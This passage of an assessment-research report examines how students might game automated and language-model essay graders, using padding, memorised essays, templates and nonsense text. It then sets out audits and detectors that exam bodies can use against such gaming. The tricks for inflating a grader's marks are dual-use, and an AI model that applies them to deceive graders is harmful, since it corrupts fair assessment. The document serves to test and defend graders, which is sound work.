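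In a passage Perelman quotes, the ETS researchers who reported the gap suggested that coaching schools might be responsible. These schools had candidates memorise large chunks of text to reproduce in the exam. A human rater might notice that the text was slightly off topic and mark it down, but e-rater would reward its good grammar and structure.

The gap has other possible explanations. A later ETS study suggested that e-rater was too lenient on grammar, overvalued long essays and sometimes undervalued content. Perelman blames its failure to detect errors with articles ("a" and "the"), of which its classroom version correctly identified only about 40%. But there was no such gap for candidates from Taiwan, who share a language with those from the mainland and might be expected to make similar errors. This fits the coaching explanation better, unless the Taiwanese candidates wrote better English.

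Even if coaching was the cause, the candidates may have been trying to impress human raters and gained the extra marks from e-rater by accident. Under the check-score arrangement, those extra marks could not count towards their final marks. ETS also developed question variants that each focus on one specific aspect of a topic, so that a memorised general essay would not answer them.

Memorising whole essays may be uncommon elsewhere. ETS publishes the GRE's essay questions in advance, and for a study reported in 2005, it sent some of them to about 2,000 people who had registered for the test. Of the 199 who described their preparation, nearly half had written practice essays, but only 4% said they had memorised any. Candidates who were given a question they had prepared for did not score significantly higher. The sample was small and slightly more able than average, and ETS did not start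 using e-rater on GRE essays until 2008, so the study is weak evidence of how people prepare for software graders.

### Which weaknesses language models may share

Repeating paragraphs, the trick that worked best in 2001, should work less well on a prompted language model, since duplicating answers lowered their marks in Walsh and Ivan's experiment. It may still work on a fine-tuned model like the one Ravindran and Choi tested.

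BABEL's nonsense would probably fail to fool a language-model grader too. Its word choices are very hard to predict, and the research on perplexity found that LLM judges tend to prefer predictable text. A model can mark down unpredictable text without understanding it, so this inference holds even if, as Williamson writes, language models lack true semantic understanding, a complaint similar to Perelman's about the older engines. It could easily be checked by marking a set of BABEL essays with a prompted model.

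The other strategies from the e-rater challenge are more likely to still work on language-model graders. An essay that uses relevant words and complex sentences but misses the point is much like the fluent but false answers that GPT-4 preferred to correct but ungrammatical ones in Wu and Aji's study. It also resembles the vague answers to which rubric judges gave undeserved credit during chatbot training. Rare words may still help a little, as they did in Walsh and Ivan's experiment.

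Memorised essays may be the most promising trick, because they are coherent, grammatical and predictable. Whether they work depends on how strictly the grading software checks that the text answers the question. Researchers could test this by having the software and human examiners mark the same good essay against its own question and then against a related one. If the software's mark fell much less than the examiners' did, candidates would have a reason to memorise essays.

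### Texas's state tests

Texas has gone much further than the GRE in letting software decide marks. A redesign of its state tests, known as STAAR, gave them six to seven times as many written questions. Marking them all by hand would have cost an estimated $15–20 million, according to the San Antonio Report. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 but expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

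The Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) describes a "hybrid" method. An engine first marks every answer written in English. People then mark at least a quarter of those answers, and their marks are final. People mark all the answers written in Spanish. The engine learns from human marks on each question, using features related to meaning and measures of writing quality such as syntax, spelling and paragraphing. It is not a prompted chatbot.

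The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts. About 72% received their final mark from the engine alone. Answers went to a person for any of three reasons:

1. They were in a random sample of about 10%.
2. The engine detected something unusual, such as words that it had not met in training.
3. The engine had low confidence that its mark would match a human's.

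A gamed essay that the engine did not flag as unusual would reach a human marker only if it fell in the random sample, which contained 9% of the essays. The confidence measure might not help, because the engine learns it by comparing its own marks with human marks. If few of the essays used for that comparison were gamed, the engine could give a gamed essay a wrong mark with high confidence.

Some answers get zero without human review, including essays that have eight words or fewer, mostly repeat the same text, or match the reading passage or question in at least 80% of their text. The repetition rule is harsher than ETS's policy, which sends repetitive essays to people. Students in grades 3 to 8 wrote 2.29 million essays. The repetition rule applied to fewer than 0.05% of essays in every grade, or at most about 1,100 in all, and the copying rule applied to about 4%.

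Neither figure measures gaming. Copying was most common in grades 3 and 4, where many pupils may have been unable to write their own answer. Nearly all pupils avoided wholesale repetition, perhaps because it earns zero or because few thought of it. Pupils who pad an essay by making each point twice in different words would not appear in either figure.

The Texas Education Agency reports that, on the random sample, the engine met all its performance criteria, which measure agreement with human scorers. One criterion requires the average machine mark to be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human mark. In the worked example earlier, nearly a quarter of the candidates could pad their answers before the gap reached that limit.

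The Texas agency retrains its engine during each round of testing on the new human-marked sample, which may discourage gaming over time. If padding became common and human scorers did not reward it, the engine would learn to give length less weight. If only a few students padded their answers, they would hardly affect the training and could keep their gains.

### Faulty scoring is a different problem

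Public arguments about the Texas engine have focused on whether it marks honest pupils too low. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, drew attention to the English II exam, where about 8 in 10 written answers scored zero in the first autumn of automated scoring, compared with about a quarter the previous spring, when people did all the scoring. State officials replied that many pupils who take the autumn test have already failed to reach the standard once.

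According to the News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*, about one-third of the tests that Dallas sent back got a higher score. At one high school, 22 of 59 scores went up, and seven pupils moved from failing to passing. The district chose which tests to send, so these figures don't measure the engine's error rate. Human scorers also disagree, so human rescoring would have raised some marks even if a person had scored the tests the first time.

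The 2025 scoring error in MCAS, the Massachusetts state tests, is another example of faulty scoring. Such faults can take marks from pupils who wrote nothing unusual. Appeals can correct some of these errors, since pupils with surprisingly low marks have a reason to complain. Pupils who gain from gaming won't ask for a new mark, so the number of successful appeals is almost no guide to how much gaming there is.

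A loss of trust may link the two problems. One critic told the Austin Chronicle that the question of automated scoring is "fundamentally about public trust". Pupils who stop believing that good work earns high scores from the software may put more effort into guessing what does.

### A year of AI judges at No More Marking

No More Marking uses language models much more directly than Texas does. Its AI judges compare pupils' writing in pairs. The company's *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* describes a recent assessment of about 70,000 pieces. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the comparisons and people make 10%.

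Daisy Christodoulou, the company's director of education, and Chris Wheadon, its chief executive, review the first year in *The black box of AI assessment*. They report that the AI judges agree with human judges on 82–83% of decisions, while two human judges agree on about 85%. The AI marks also rise with pupils' age in the pattern expected from earlier research. When the company split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results were about equally consistent from one assessment to the next in both groups.

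Christodoulou writes that she has tried to think like a hacker and "cannot see any systematic way" to game the judges. After each assessment, she reads the best and worst pieces and those on which people and software disagreed most. She attributes most of the large disagreements to people who pressed the wrong button or were misled by bad handwriting.

This is useful evidence against obvious faults, and it comes from someone who has read a lot of pupils' writing. But the company sells the service, and the same article offers free credits to schools that try it. All three statistical checks also use ordinary writing. A judge that rewarded length too much might still pass them, because older pupils tend to write more, and those who write a lot in one assessment will probably do so in the next. Christodoulou's reading would reveal gaming only if some pupils had tried it, and most had little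 reason to in a school assessment.

Christodoulou and Wheadon say that human judges see every piece twice, which would immediately alert them to a problem with the AI. With a 90/10 split between AI and human judgments, each piece gets about 20 comparisons, two of them human. Suppose that gaming raises a piece's chance of winning an AI comparison from 50% to 70% but leaves its chance with human judges at 50%. The piece would win an average of 13.6 of its 20 comparisons, compared with 10 without gaming and 14 if the AI made every decision. The human comparisons would therefore remove only a tenth of the gain.

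Two human decisions are also weak evidence about a single piece of writing. A piece with a 50% chance of winning each comparison loses both 25% of the time, but a piece that deserves its 70% chance also loses both about 9% of the time. Human decisions are more likely to reveal a habit that thousands of pupils share.

The human judges may do more good as a deterrent. Eedi's *Five Things I Learned from Daisy Christodoulou About AI and Assessment* reports her view that students are far less likely to try to game a system if they know a person is involved. She expects that if software did all the judging, students would try to game it even if that were hard, and that the attempt would itself be a problem. This is plausible, but she gives no evidence for it there.

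The company could test its claim by running its own e-rater challenge. Outsiders would be told how the AI judges work and given many attempts to raise an ordinary piece's results without improving it, with a prize for success. Human judges would then compare the original and altered versions with the same set of other pieces. The claim would fail if the changes raised the piece's win rate clearly more with the AI judges than with the human judges. Christodoulou and Wheadon list gaming among the things they still have to work on, and say they have a few ideas for tests to expose weaknesses.

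### Ofqual's position in 2026

England's regulated exams, which include GCSEs and A levels, have stricter rules than Texas's state tests. Williamson's working paper restates Ofqual's 2024 policy. An exam body that used AI alone to decide a student's mark would break Ofqual's regulations, which require human judgement in marking. The policy also cites the risks of bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency.

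Part of the paper goes further and rules out AI as the "sole or primary marker". This wording would also exclude a hybrid system in which software marked every script and people re-marked a sample, because the software would be the primary marker. The Texas method would break the rule under either wording, because the engine alone marks most answers there.

Ofqual encourages research into the use of AI for quality assurance, with people as the main markers. Software could mark the same scripts as the examiners and flag large disagreements, or find unusual answers that need a closer look. As in ETS's check-score arrangement, the software's mark would not count towards the result, which would limit gaming. A candidate could still benefit if the person reviewing a disagreement saw the software's high mark and was swayed by it. Texas avoids this by hiding the engine's marks from its human scorers.

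Williamson lists gaming among the possible negative effects of AI marking on teaching and learning, along with a narrowing of what exams measure. She says exam bodies should investigate and monitor the risk of gaming, but does not claim that it is already happening. She also concludes that current evidence doesn't support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, so each use needs its own evidence. The regulator still has to decide how much human involvement would be enough.

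### No confirmed case

None of these accounts contains a confirmed case of a candidate gaming an LLM grader in a high-stakes exam. This is weak evidence that it does not happen, because candidates have had few opportunities. In England the rules prevent an LLM grader from deciding a mark by itself, and the longest records, from the GRE and Texas, concern engines trained on marked essays. Successful gaming would also be hard to recognise, because a padded or memorised essay can look like the work of a candidate who writes at length or has revised well.

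Candidates have learned surface habits for human markers. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where readers found a whole batch that used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. The readers could spot the pattern because they had the whole batch. A language model that marks each essay in a separate call would receive only one candidate's essay, in which these connecting words would look ordinary.

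## Testing a grader for exploitability before the exam

Before the exam, an exam body can measure how exploitable a grader is by simulating gaming on real scripts. Higgins and Heilman (2014) argued in *Managing What We Can Measure* that such testing becomes critical as software marks more consequential exams.

ETS holds a patent on the basic method, *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Susceptibility of Automated Scoring Engines* (Higgins, Bejar and colleagues, 2019). It describes a program that runs a set of answers through a scoring engine, makes the same change to each answer, and runs them through again. The average rise is called the "score lift". Walsh and Ivan used the same design for their padding tests. Neither procedure includes human marks for the altered answers, which an audit of exploitability needs because a score lift can include marks that the change deserved.

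| Step in the audit | Basis |
|---|---|
| Take real scripts at several mark levels and change one feature at a time | Published practice |
| Have the grader mark both versions | Published practice |
| Have examiners mark both versions blind | Inferred from the evidence |
| Subtract the examiners' gain from the grader's, and count scripts that cross a grade boundary | Inferred from the evidence |
| Test combinations of changes | Published practice |
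| Test rewrites limited to what candidates could do | Inferred from the evidence |
| Repeat the audit when the model changes | Partly published practice |

### Building the pairs

Walsh and Ivan divided their scoring scale into ten equal bands and randomly picked at most two answers from each band for each of their 30 questions. This gave them similar numbers of weak and strong answers, which matters because a stock phrase may help weak answers more than strong ones. They sorted the answers by the software's scores. An exam body should sort by examiners' marks, because a grader with a length bias would put some long, weak scripts in the higher bands.

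The scripts should come from the exam body's own candidates. ai@cam, which ran the OpRaise project, recommends that institutions test AI on their own materials, students and marking practices, because the project's results varied so much between universities. In England, a new question has no scripts yet, so the audit would have to use scripts from an earlier session or a mock exam. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues, who advise checking the software again on each new exam but concede that this is a major hurdle, because people have to mark the new questions.

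*Evaluation Toolkit For Robustness Testing Of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems* (2020) sorts changes to an essay into four groups, which are adding text, deleting it, modifying its structure, and replacing it with machine-generated nonsense. The ETS patent's changes include inserting words from the question or from a list of academic words, and swapping words for longer or rarer synonyms. Based on the experiments on length and style, tests of an LLM grader could add a stock sentence, a point restated in new words, headings or an irrelevant citation, or make the tone more confident.

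A subject expert has to check that each change doesn't alter the content. If a language model makes the changes, it should come from a different model family than the grader, since some graders give higher marks to prose like their own. The audit should also include unaltered copies to show how much marks vary when nothing has changed.

To test whether a grader rewards memorised answers, an auditor can keep each answer and change the question. Walsh and Ivan did this with 545 answers. The average score fell from 3.11 to 1.69 when the new question tested a different skill, but only to 2.38 when it tested the same skill. Only 13% of the same-skill answers got the lowest possible score, although Walsh and Ivan conclude that a strong but off-topic answer is likely to get it. A candidate who memorises one good answer about teamwork might therefore keep a fair part of that answer's score on another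 teamwork question. Only human marks for the same mismatched answers would show whether that is too generous.

### Marking both versions blind

The human markers in the 2020 toolkit study knew the original answer's score when they marked the altered version, and they all scored every altered version lower. The lower scores may have been right, but a marker who knows that an answer has been altered will look for faults in it.

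In an audit, no examiner should mark two versions of the same script, and the altered scripts should be mixed with ordinary ones. Assigning scripts at random prevents strict examiners from getting more of one version than the other. Examiners also need to re-mark the originals, because scripts selected for their low marks tend to score higher the second time, even if the alteration has no effect.

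### Calculating exploitability

If *M* is the grader's mark, *H* is the examiners' mark, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the original and altered versions, then

exploitability = mean(*M*₂ − *M*₁) − mean(*H*₂ − *H*₁).

Suppose an exam body adds a memorised introduction to six scripts marked out of 30, with a grade boundary of 18. All the marks below are invented.

| Script | Grader: original | Grader: altered | Examiners: original | Examiners: altered | Grader's gain minus examiners' gain |
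|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 12 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| C | 16 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| D | 17 | 19 | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| E | 21 | 22 | 20 | 21 | 0 |
| F | 25 | 25 | 27 | 26 | 1 |

On average, the grader gives the altered scripts 1.67 more marks than the originals and the examiners give them 0.17 more, so the exploitability is 1.5 marks. Adding the introduction moves scripts C and D, a third of the sample, across the boundary under the grader's marks, but moves none across under the examiners' marks.

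Script F shows why the exam body should report both gains as well as the difference. The grader gives F no extra marks for the introduction, so the candidate has no reason to add it. F still adds to the exploitability because the examiners marked the altered version down.

A sample with equal numbers of scripts at each mark level needs to be weighted to represent the candidates. If 60% of candidates resembled C and D, 20% resembled A and B, and 20% resembled E and F, the weighted exploitability would be 1.7 marks. The share of scripts crossing the boundary needs the same weighting. If the exam body rescales the grader's marks before it issues results, it should calculate both figures from the rescaled marks.

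### How many pairs the audit needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest shift worth detecting, δ, and on the standard deviation of the figures in the last column of the table, σ. For an 80% chance of detecting a real shift and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the formula is

*n* = [(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/δ]².

If σ is 2 marks and δ is 0.5 marks, *n* is (2.8 × 4)², or about 126 pairs.

A σ of 2 may be too low, because examiners disagree for reasons unrelated to the change. If the random error in one examiner's mark has a standard deviation of 3, the difference between two examiners' marks has a standard deviation of √(9 + 9), or 4.2. The audit would then need about 565 pairs, even if the change affected every script equally. Averaging four examiners' marks on each version would reduce this to about 142 pairs, but the total amount of marking would be the same.

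Testing many changes also raises the risk of a false alarm. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one is 40%. Using a 0.5% level for each test lowers that chance to about 5% but increases the number of pairs needed from 126 to about 213.

Applying ten changes separately to 126 scripts produces 1,386 versions, including the originals. Examiners would need 231 hours to mark them all at ten minutes each. The exam body can save time by running the grader first and sending examiners only the originals and the versions with changes that raised the grader's marks. If three of the ten changes raised marks, the examiners would need 84 hours.

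A grader may be exploitable even if the test result is not statistically significant. With 126 pairs and a σ of 2, the margin of error is about 0.35 marks either way, so the true exploitability could be as high as 0.55 when the measured value is 0.2. The exam body should decide beforehand how much exploitability it will accept, and pass the grader only if the top of the range is below that limit. Walsh and Ivan also planned for precision, using simulations that showed they needed at least 500 answers to get a 95% confidence interval less than 0.2 standard deviations wide.

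### Combined changes and limited rewrites

Changes that each raise a score slightly may raise it more when combined. The ETS patent reports a test of three scoring engines on ten questions. The test combined up to two extra copies of the answer with up to 30 words from the question and up to 30 academic words. Two extra copies alone raised the most vulnerable engine's scores by 0.18 points on average. The best combination for each question raised that engine's scores by more than 1 point on four of the ten.

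These figures exaggerate the benefit of combining changes, because they compare an average with the best of 54 combinations, some of which will do well by luck. An exam body can avoid this by choosing the best combination on half of its scripts and measuring how far that combination exploits the grader on the other half.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Three changes with seven, five and six settings give 210 combinations. Higgins and colleagues suggest abandoning unpromising combinations early. For example, if four copies of an answer score lower than three, the program does not try five. This saves time but can miss a combination that works only at a skipped setting.

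Testers in the audit should have no more help than candidates would have. For an invigilated exam, they should write their stock phrases before they see the question and use the same ones on every script. If candidates usually run out of time, testers should also cut as many words from the end of each altered script as the phrases add. For an open-book exam, testers can prepare longer passages and copy from the materials provided.

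For coursework, testers could have a publicly available model repeatedly mark and revise a script against the published mark scheme, up to a limit of perhaps ten drafts, and choose the draft it marks highest. The exam body's grader and blind examiners would then mark the original and the chosen draft. Because some revisions will be real improvements, testers would subtract the rise in the examiners' mark from the rise in the grader's. Repeating the test with limits of one and three drafts would show how many marks a candidate gains from extra rounds of feedback.

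### The evidence for each remedy, and its cost

A remedy should remove the reward for padding but keep the reward for content. To test this, the audit needs extra pairs in which the longer version adds something the mark scheme credits, such as a second valid reason. If examiners give 3 marks for the extra reason and the adjusted grader gives only 1, a candidate who includes it loses 2 marks because of the remedy.

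Telling the grader to ignore style takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it works is poor. Both models that Jadhav and colleagues tested took marks off essays in slang despite such an instruction. The study did not test the same essays without the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced the penalty a little. It also forbade only penalties, whereas gaming depends on undeserved rewards. Such an instruction shouldn't harm long answers, but it would be wrong for an exam that gives marks for language.

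The case for marking each criterion separately is stronger. In Wu and Aji's study, this method made GPT-4 give more weight to factual errors. Walsh and Ivan's system, which looks for specific behaviours before it computes a score, gave no extra marks for filler. An answer that is long because it makes more points should keep its marks, since each point can meet a criterion.

However, separate criteria can make marks less accurate. The best model that Kucia and colleagues tested reached a QWK of 0.60 on essays with one overall mark, 0.41 on essays with three criteria, and 0.32 on essays with six. The essays came from different collections, so the number of criteria may not explain the decline. Describing every mark level in full improved agreement on the overall mark but reduced it on the separate criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, also reports that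 detailed rubrics help on some tasks and hurt on others, particularly when they include irrelevant criteria. Walsh and Ivan trained their system on 26,571 human-rated answers instead of relying on a prompt alone, but an exam body does not have such answers for a new question.

Kucia and colleagues recommend a statistical correction that uses a small set of human-marked essays to estimate how harsh the grader is, then adjusts all its marks by that amount. This makes the general level of marks fairer but doesn't reduce the advantage from gaming. If the correction adds 1 mark to every script, an original that scored 12 now scores 13 and a padded version that scored 14 now scores 15, so the padding still gains 2 marks.

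Correcting for length reduces the reward for padding, but it is the most likely of the five remedies to harm good answers. If an exam body deducted 1 mark for every 100 words above the average length, a candidate who went 200 words over to make two more valid points would lose 2 marks.

Using several models reduces random error but not the biases they share. All five models in Kucia and colleagues' study marked more harshly than people on all three collections, so averaging their marks would not have removed the harshness. Averaging also adds no penalty for long answers. If padding has an exploitability of 1.5 marks with one model, 1.0 with a second and 0.5 with a third, the average mark has an exploitability of 1.0, which is worse than the third model alone. The exam body also has to pay for three sets of calls and audit the combination again whenever one of the models changes.

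Human second marking has the best evidence, because the examiner's mark does not depend on the software's weaknesses. Its protection depends on how the exam body combines the marks. Averaging one human mark with one software mark halves the exploitability, from 1.5 marks to 0.75 in the example above. Using the software's mark only to trigger a second human marking removes the exploitability, provided the examiners do not see that mark. Good long answers are then as safe as under human marking today.

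Human checking takes up examiners' time. Williamson notes that having a person review every AI mark saves nothing, and that reviewers may be drawn towards the AI's mark. Checking only a sample takes less time, but if the reviewers find a wrong mark that nobody can explain, the exam body may have to re-mark every script by hand. Williamson also reports that Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) studied generative AI scoring and concluded that the evidence was too weak to support using the scores operationally unless they were combined with e-rater scores, human ratings or both.

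On this evidence, an exam body should start with separate criteria and human second marking, and use a length correction only if the audit shows that good long answers keep their marks. It should then repeat the whole audit with the remedies in place. Casabianca and colleagues warn that this kind of work is slow and expensive, so a general-purpose model may be less cost-effective than exam bodies hope.

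### Publishing or withholding the criteria

Williamson reports strong agreement among assessment experts that students should know when AI scores their work and that the scoring should be explainable. Candidates need to know what earns marks in order to prepare for an exam or challenge a result. Publishing the criteria also reduces the advantage of candidates who can pay a coaching company to work them out.

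The argument for secrecy, which Williamson raises, is that gaming may grow as more people become aware of the scoring. Companies that sell scoring software also have commercial reasons to keep its details private. But those details can leak, and candidates who can use a similar model may be able to game the grader without them.

Nobody appears to have compared gaming in the same exam with the criteria published and with them withheld. An audit could estimate the difference by giving one group of testers only the mark scheme and another group the mark scheme, the full prompt and the model's name. If the exploitability were 0.6 marks for the first group and 0.7 for the second, secrecy would be reducing it by only 0.1 marks. A large difference would be a reason to fix the grader before relying on it, since one leak could remove the protection.

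Deciding what to publish is also harder for a prompted model than for a feature-based engine. An exam body can publish a feature-based engine's features and weights, but publishing a general-purpose model's prompt does not reveal which surface features the model rewards. Audit results come closer to showing this. A reasonable compromise is to publish the mark scheme, the role of the software and the overall exploitability, and to withhold the specific phrases that inflated marks until the exam body has dealt with them.

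### When the model changes

An audit applies only to the model and prompt that the exam body tested. Suppliers can alter a model they run on their own computers. Williamson quotes Tate and colleagues, who warn that models may be "changed without warning or notice". An exam body can reduce this risk by using a fixed version or by running an open model on its own machines.

A newer or larger model is not necessarily a safer grader. In Kucia and colleagues' study, the largest Llama model was harsher than the 70B version on all three collections, and with the short prompt it agreed less with human markers on each. Adding the full mark scheme to the prompt also made a difference, cutting GPT-OSS 120B's average harshness from 1.47 marks to 0.68 on a six-point scale for the essays with one overall mark. These are changes in general severity, and nobody has measured how exploitability changes between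 versions. But a change that moves the average by most of a mark could easily alter the reward for padding too.

ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2022) describes a testing programme that checks, once a year or before an upgrade, whether its scoring engine still recognises unusual answers, such as off-topic or very short ones. For upgrades, the guide also recommends comparing the new scoring model's marks and accuracy with those of the current one. An audit needs these checks, but they do not measure how many marks a candidate could gain by gaming the grader.

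An exam body can repeat the audit by adapting the guide's method for human markers. One programme checked whether its examiners' standards had drifted by mixing 2,000 scripts from the previous three years with new ones, without telling the examiners which were old. It investigated any score point where the average new mark differed from the original by more than 0.25. An exam body can similarly keep its matched pairs and have each new model mark them. Because the scripts are the same, it can reuse the examiners' marks from the first audit and pay only for the calls to the model.

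The pairs have to stay private, because a later model might otherwise train on them. They also cover only tricks that worked, or might have worked, on the old model. The new model may have different weaknesses, so testers need to repeat the search for combinations and rewrites, and examiners need to mark any new tricks the testers find.

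## Detecting gamed answers in a live exam

The pre-exam audit compares two versions of one answer, but in a live exam each candidate hands in only one, so the exam body doesn't know what it would have earned without any padding or stock phrases. It has to look for indirect signs of gaming in the script itself, in a software mark far above a human one, or in changes across thousands of scripts.

### Flags on a single script

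*Atypical Inputs in Educational Applications* (Yoon, Cahill and colleagues, 2018) describes automatic checks for answers that scoring software may not mark correctly. The checks can run when the software receives an answer, when it measures the answer's features, and when it computes the mark.

The simplest checks compare sequences of words. A repetition flag marks answers in which a sequence occurs more than once, and a copied-prompt flag marks answers that share a sequence with the question. Candidates can avoid both by rewording. An off-topic flag can compare the answer's vocabulary with the question's, but an off-topic answer may be honest. Samant, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments*, point out that the candidate may have misunderstood the question or typed in the wrong box.

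Developers have usually added such checks after pupils found a trick. Ravitch (2018), in *Robo grading student essays is garbage*, quotes a press report about pupils who wrote one good paragraph and copied it four times, or padded their essays with long quotations from the set text. The developers changed the software to detect each trick.

Incoherent prose needs a different kind of flag. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) trained a program to distinguish essays produced by the BABEL nonsense generator from genuine exam essays with similar e-rater scores. It made no mistakes on 41,260 test essays. The task was easy because BABEL uses such rare words that e-rater's vocabulary measure alone could separate the two groups almost perfectly.

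Cahill and colleagues then ran the flag on 434,656 essays from real exams. According to their results table, it picked out 90, or about 1 in 4,800. (The abstract gives the total as 76, which is the table's figure for one task.) Human markers had given all but one of the 90 the lowest mark or no mark. False alarms were therefore rare and would have made little difference to candidates' marks.

They also tested a more general measure of coherence. They represented each word by a list of numbers based on how news articles use it, then averaged the similarity between every pair of words in the essay. BABEL essays scored lower than genuine ones on all five exam tasks, with little overlap on four of them. On the fifth, in which candidates compare two sources, the overlap was so large that a cut-off strict enough to catch most BABEL essays would also have flagged many genuine ones.

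### Looking for unusual essays

An exam body can also flag any essay that differs greatly from those used to train the scoring engine, without having to specify which trick to look for. Lochbaum and colleagues (2013) described this approach for the Intelligent Essay Assessor, an engine owned by Pearson, which publishes and runs exams. According to Cahill and colleagues, it combined fixed rules with statistics, and operators could make it stricter for high-stakes exams. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems*, a Pearson report by Hughes and Clesham (2024), cites that work as early evidence that the software identified unusual answers effectively, but gives no accuracy figures.

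A companion paper explains the statistics. Foltz, Rosenstein and Lochbaum (2013), in *Improving performance of automated scoring through detection of outliers*, measure how far an essay lies from the training essays with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how features normally go together. For two features *x* and *y*, both in standard deviations from the average and with a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is

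*D*² = (*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) / (1 − ρ²).

Suppose *x* is length, *y* is the amount of relevant content, and their correlation ρ is 0.6. An essay 1.5 SDs above average on both has a *D*² of 2.8. If both features follow bell curves, about a quarter of essays are at least that unusual. An essay just as long but 1.5 SDs below average in content has a *D*² of 11.25, which only about 1 essay in 280 would reach. Padding would produce this combination, though neither the length nor the content is remarkable alone.

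Essay features often have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts. Foltz and colleagues found this for measures of coherence and word patterns in 559 essays on one question, and warn that a method that assumes a bell curve would wrongly flag a significant number of essays that the engine could have scored accurately. The method also works only while gaming is unusual, because a padded essay doesn't stand out if many of the training essays are padded too.

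### Memorised templates

Pearson has had to deal with large-scale gaming on the Pearson Test of English (PTE), which people take to qualify for study, work or residency. Candidates memorise a template, an all-purpose essay with gaps for the topic. One that Samant and colleagues found online opens with a claim of "a colossal upsurge in the number of people believing that", followed by a blank.

Their detector works in four steps:

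1. Divide known templates into shorter pieces, because candidates mix pieces from several templates.
2. Move along the answer and compare each short run of words with those pieces and with the question, allowing for small differences in spelling.
3. Count the words that match neither, which are probably the candidate's own, and calculate their share of the answer.
4. Feed these figures into a classifier trained on 213 answers that experts had labelled, and flag the answer if the classifier's score is above 0.8.

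On 106 other answers, the detector flagged 32 of the 55 that relied heavily on templates (58%) and none of the remaining 51. Because the second group is small, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 7%. Some of the missed answers used templates that were not on the list.

People also find templates hard to identify. In a separate exercise, two readers judged whether each of 4,000 answers used a template. They agreed on 77% of them, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.45. Samant and colleagues explain that readers often give a template the benefit of the doubt the first time they see it, and recognise it only after several candidates have used nearly the same words.

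The live version of the system gives each PTE essay a gaming score from 0 to 1. Since 2022, it has automatically given a mark of zero to answers above a threshold. Hughes and Clesham report that two people who did not know the gaming scores checked 2,000 essays and agreed with each other on 1,530. Of those 1,530, the software had flagged 16 (about 1%) that neither person considered gamed. A later review concluded that the software was right about all 16.

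That review is weaker evidence than the blind check, because the reviewers knew which essays they were looking at and why. The 1% figure also leaves out the 470 essays that the two people disagreed on, which probably include the hardest cases.

These detectors protect grading engines trained on marked answers. Nobody appears to have published accuracy figures for a flag that protects an LLM grader. Word matching would work the same way with either kind of grader. Flags based on unusual features might need adjusting, because an LLM grader may have different weaknesses.

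### When the software's mark is much higher than a person's

If a person and a language model both mark a script, a much higher mark from the model could be a sign of gaming. But models tend to mark towards the middle, so they also produce such gaps on weak scripts that are honest.

Suppose that examiners' marks average 60 with an SD of 10, that the software's marks average 60 with an SD of 5, and that the two correlate at 0.6. Among honest scripts that an examiner marks at 50, the software's marks average 60 + 0.6 × (5/10) × (50 − 60) = 57, with an SD of 4. Suppose also that padding raises the software's mark by 6 and doesn't change the examiner's. The table compares two rules. The first flags a script if the software's mark is more than 10 above the examiner's, and the second flags it if the software's mark is more than 6.6 above the average software mark for scripts with the same examiner's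 mark.

| Script | Examiner's mark | Average software mark | Flagged by the 10-mark rule | Flagged by the adjusted rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, honest | 50 | 57 | 23% | 5% |
| Weak, padded | 50 | 63 | 77% | 44% |
| Strong, honest | 70 | 63 | 0% | 5% |
| Strong, padded | 70 | 69 | 0.3% | 44% |

The 10-mark rule mostly flags weak writers and almost never catches a strong candidate who pads. The adjusted rule treats weak and strong writers alike, but it still misses more than half of the padded scripts. Some of its false positives will be scripts that the examiner marked too harshly, so a second human mark may be useful even when the candidate hasn't gamed the grader.

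The first examiner should mark without seeing the software's mark, because seeing it may shrink the gap between the two. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,339 teachers in Greece received a piece of work with a deliberately wrong mark, labelled as either a colleague's or an AI's. When the mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the right mark than those who thought it came from a colleague. When it was too high, as it would be after successful gaming, the label made no difference, though teachers may still have leaned towards the mark they saw under either label. Williamson recommends marking in parallel to avoid this.

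If only software has marked the script, the exam body can compare the mark for each answer with the mark predicted from the candidate's other answers. This test is weak because the prediction is imprecise. If a mark on one question correlates at 0.6 with the average of the candidate's other marks, the prediction errors still have a standard deviation 0.8 times that of the marks themselves (√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8). A candidate who happened to revise the right topic could therefore look suspicious. A candidate who pads every answer raises the predicted mark along with the actual one, so the prediction should use only answers that padding cannot affect, such as those to multiple-choice questions.

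### Changes between sittings

Gaming that is too slight to detect in one script may still affect the averages. The exam body can track vocabulary and layout over several sittings, just as it can track length to detect padding like that in the earlier example.

To tell gaming from better teaching, the exam body needs people to re-mark a random sample of scripts at every sitting. Human marks for flagged scripts alone would show how many flags were right, but not what was happening in all the others. If *M* is the average software mark, *H* is the average human mark on the same random sample, and the subscripts are the two sittings, then

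drift = (*M*₂ − *M*₁) − (*H*₂ − *H*₁).

Old scripts, used as in the pre-exam audit, can show whether the human markers' standard or the software itself has changed.

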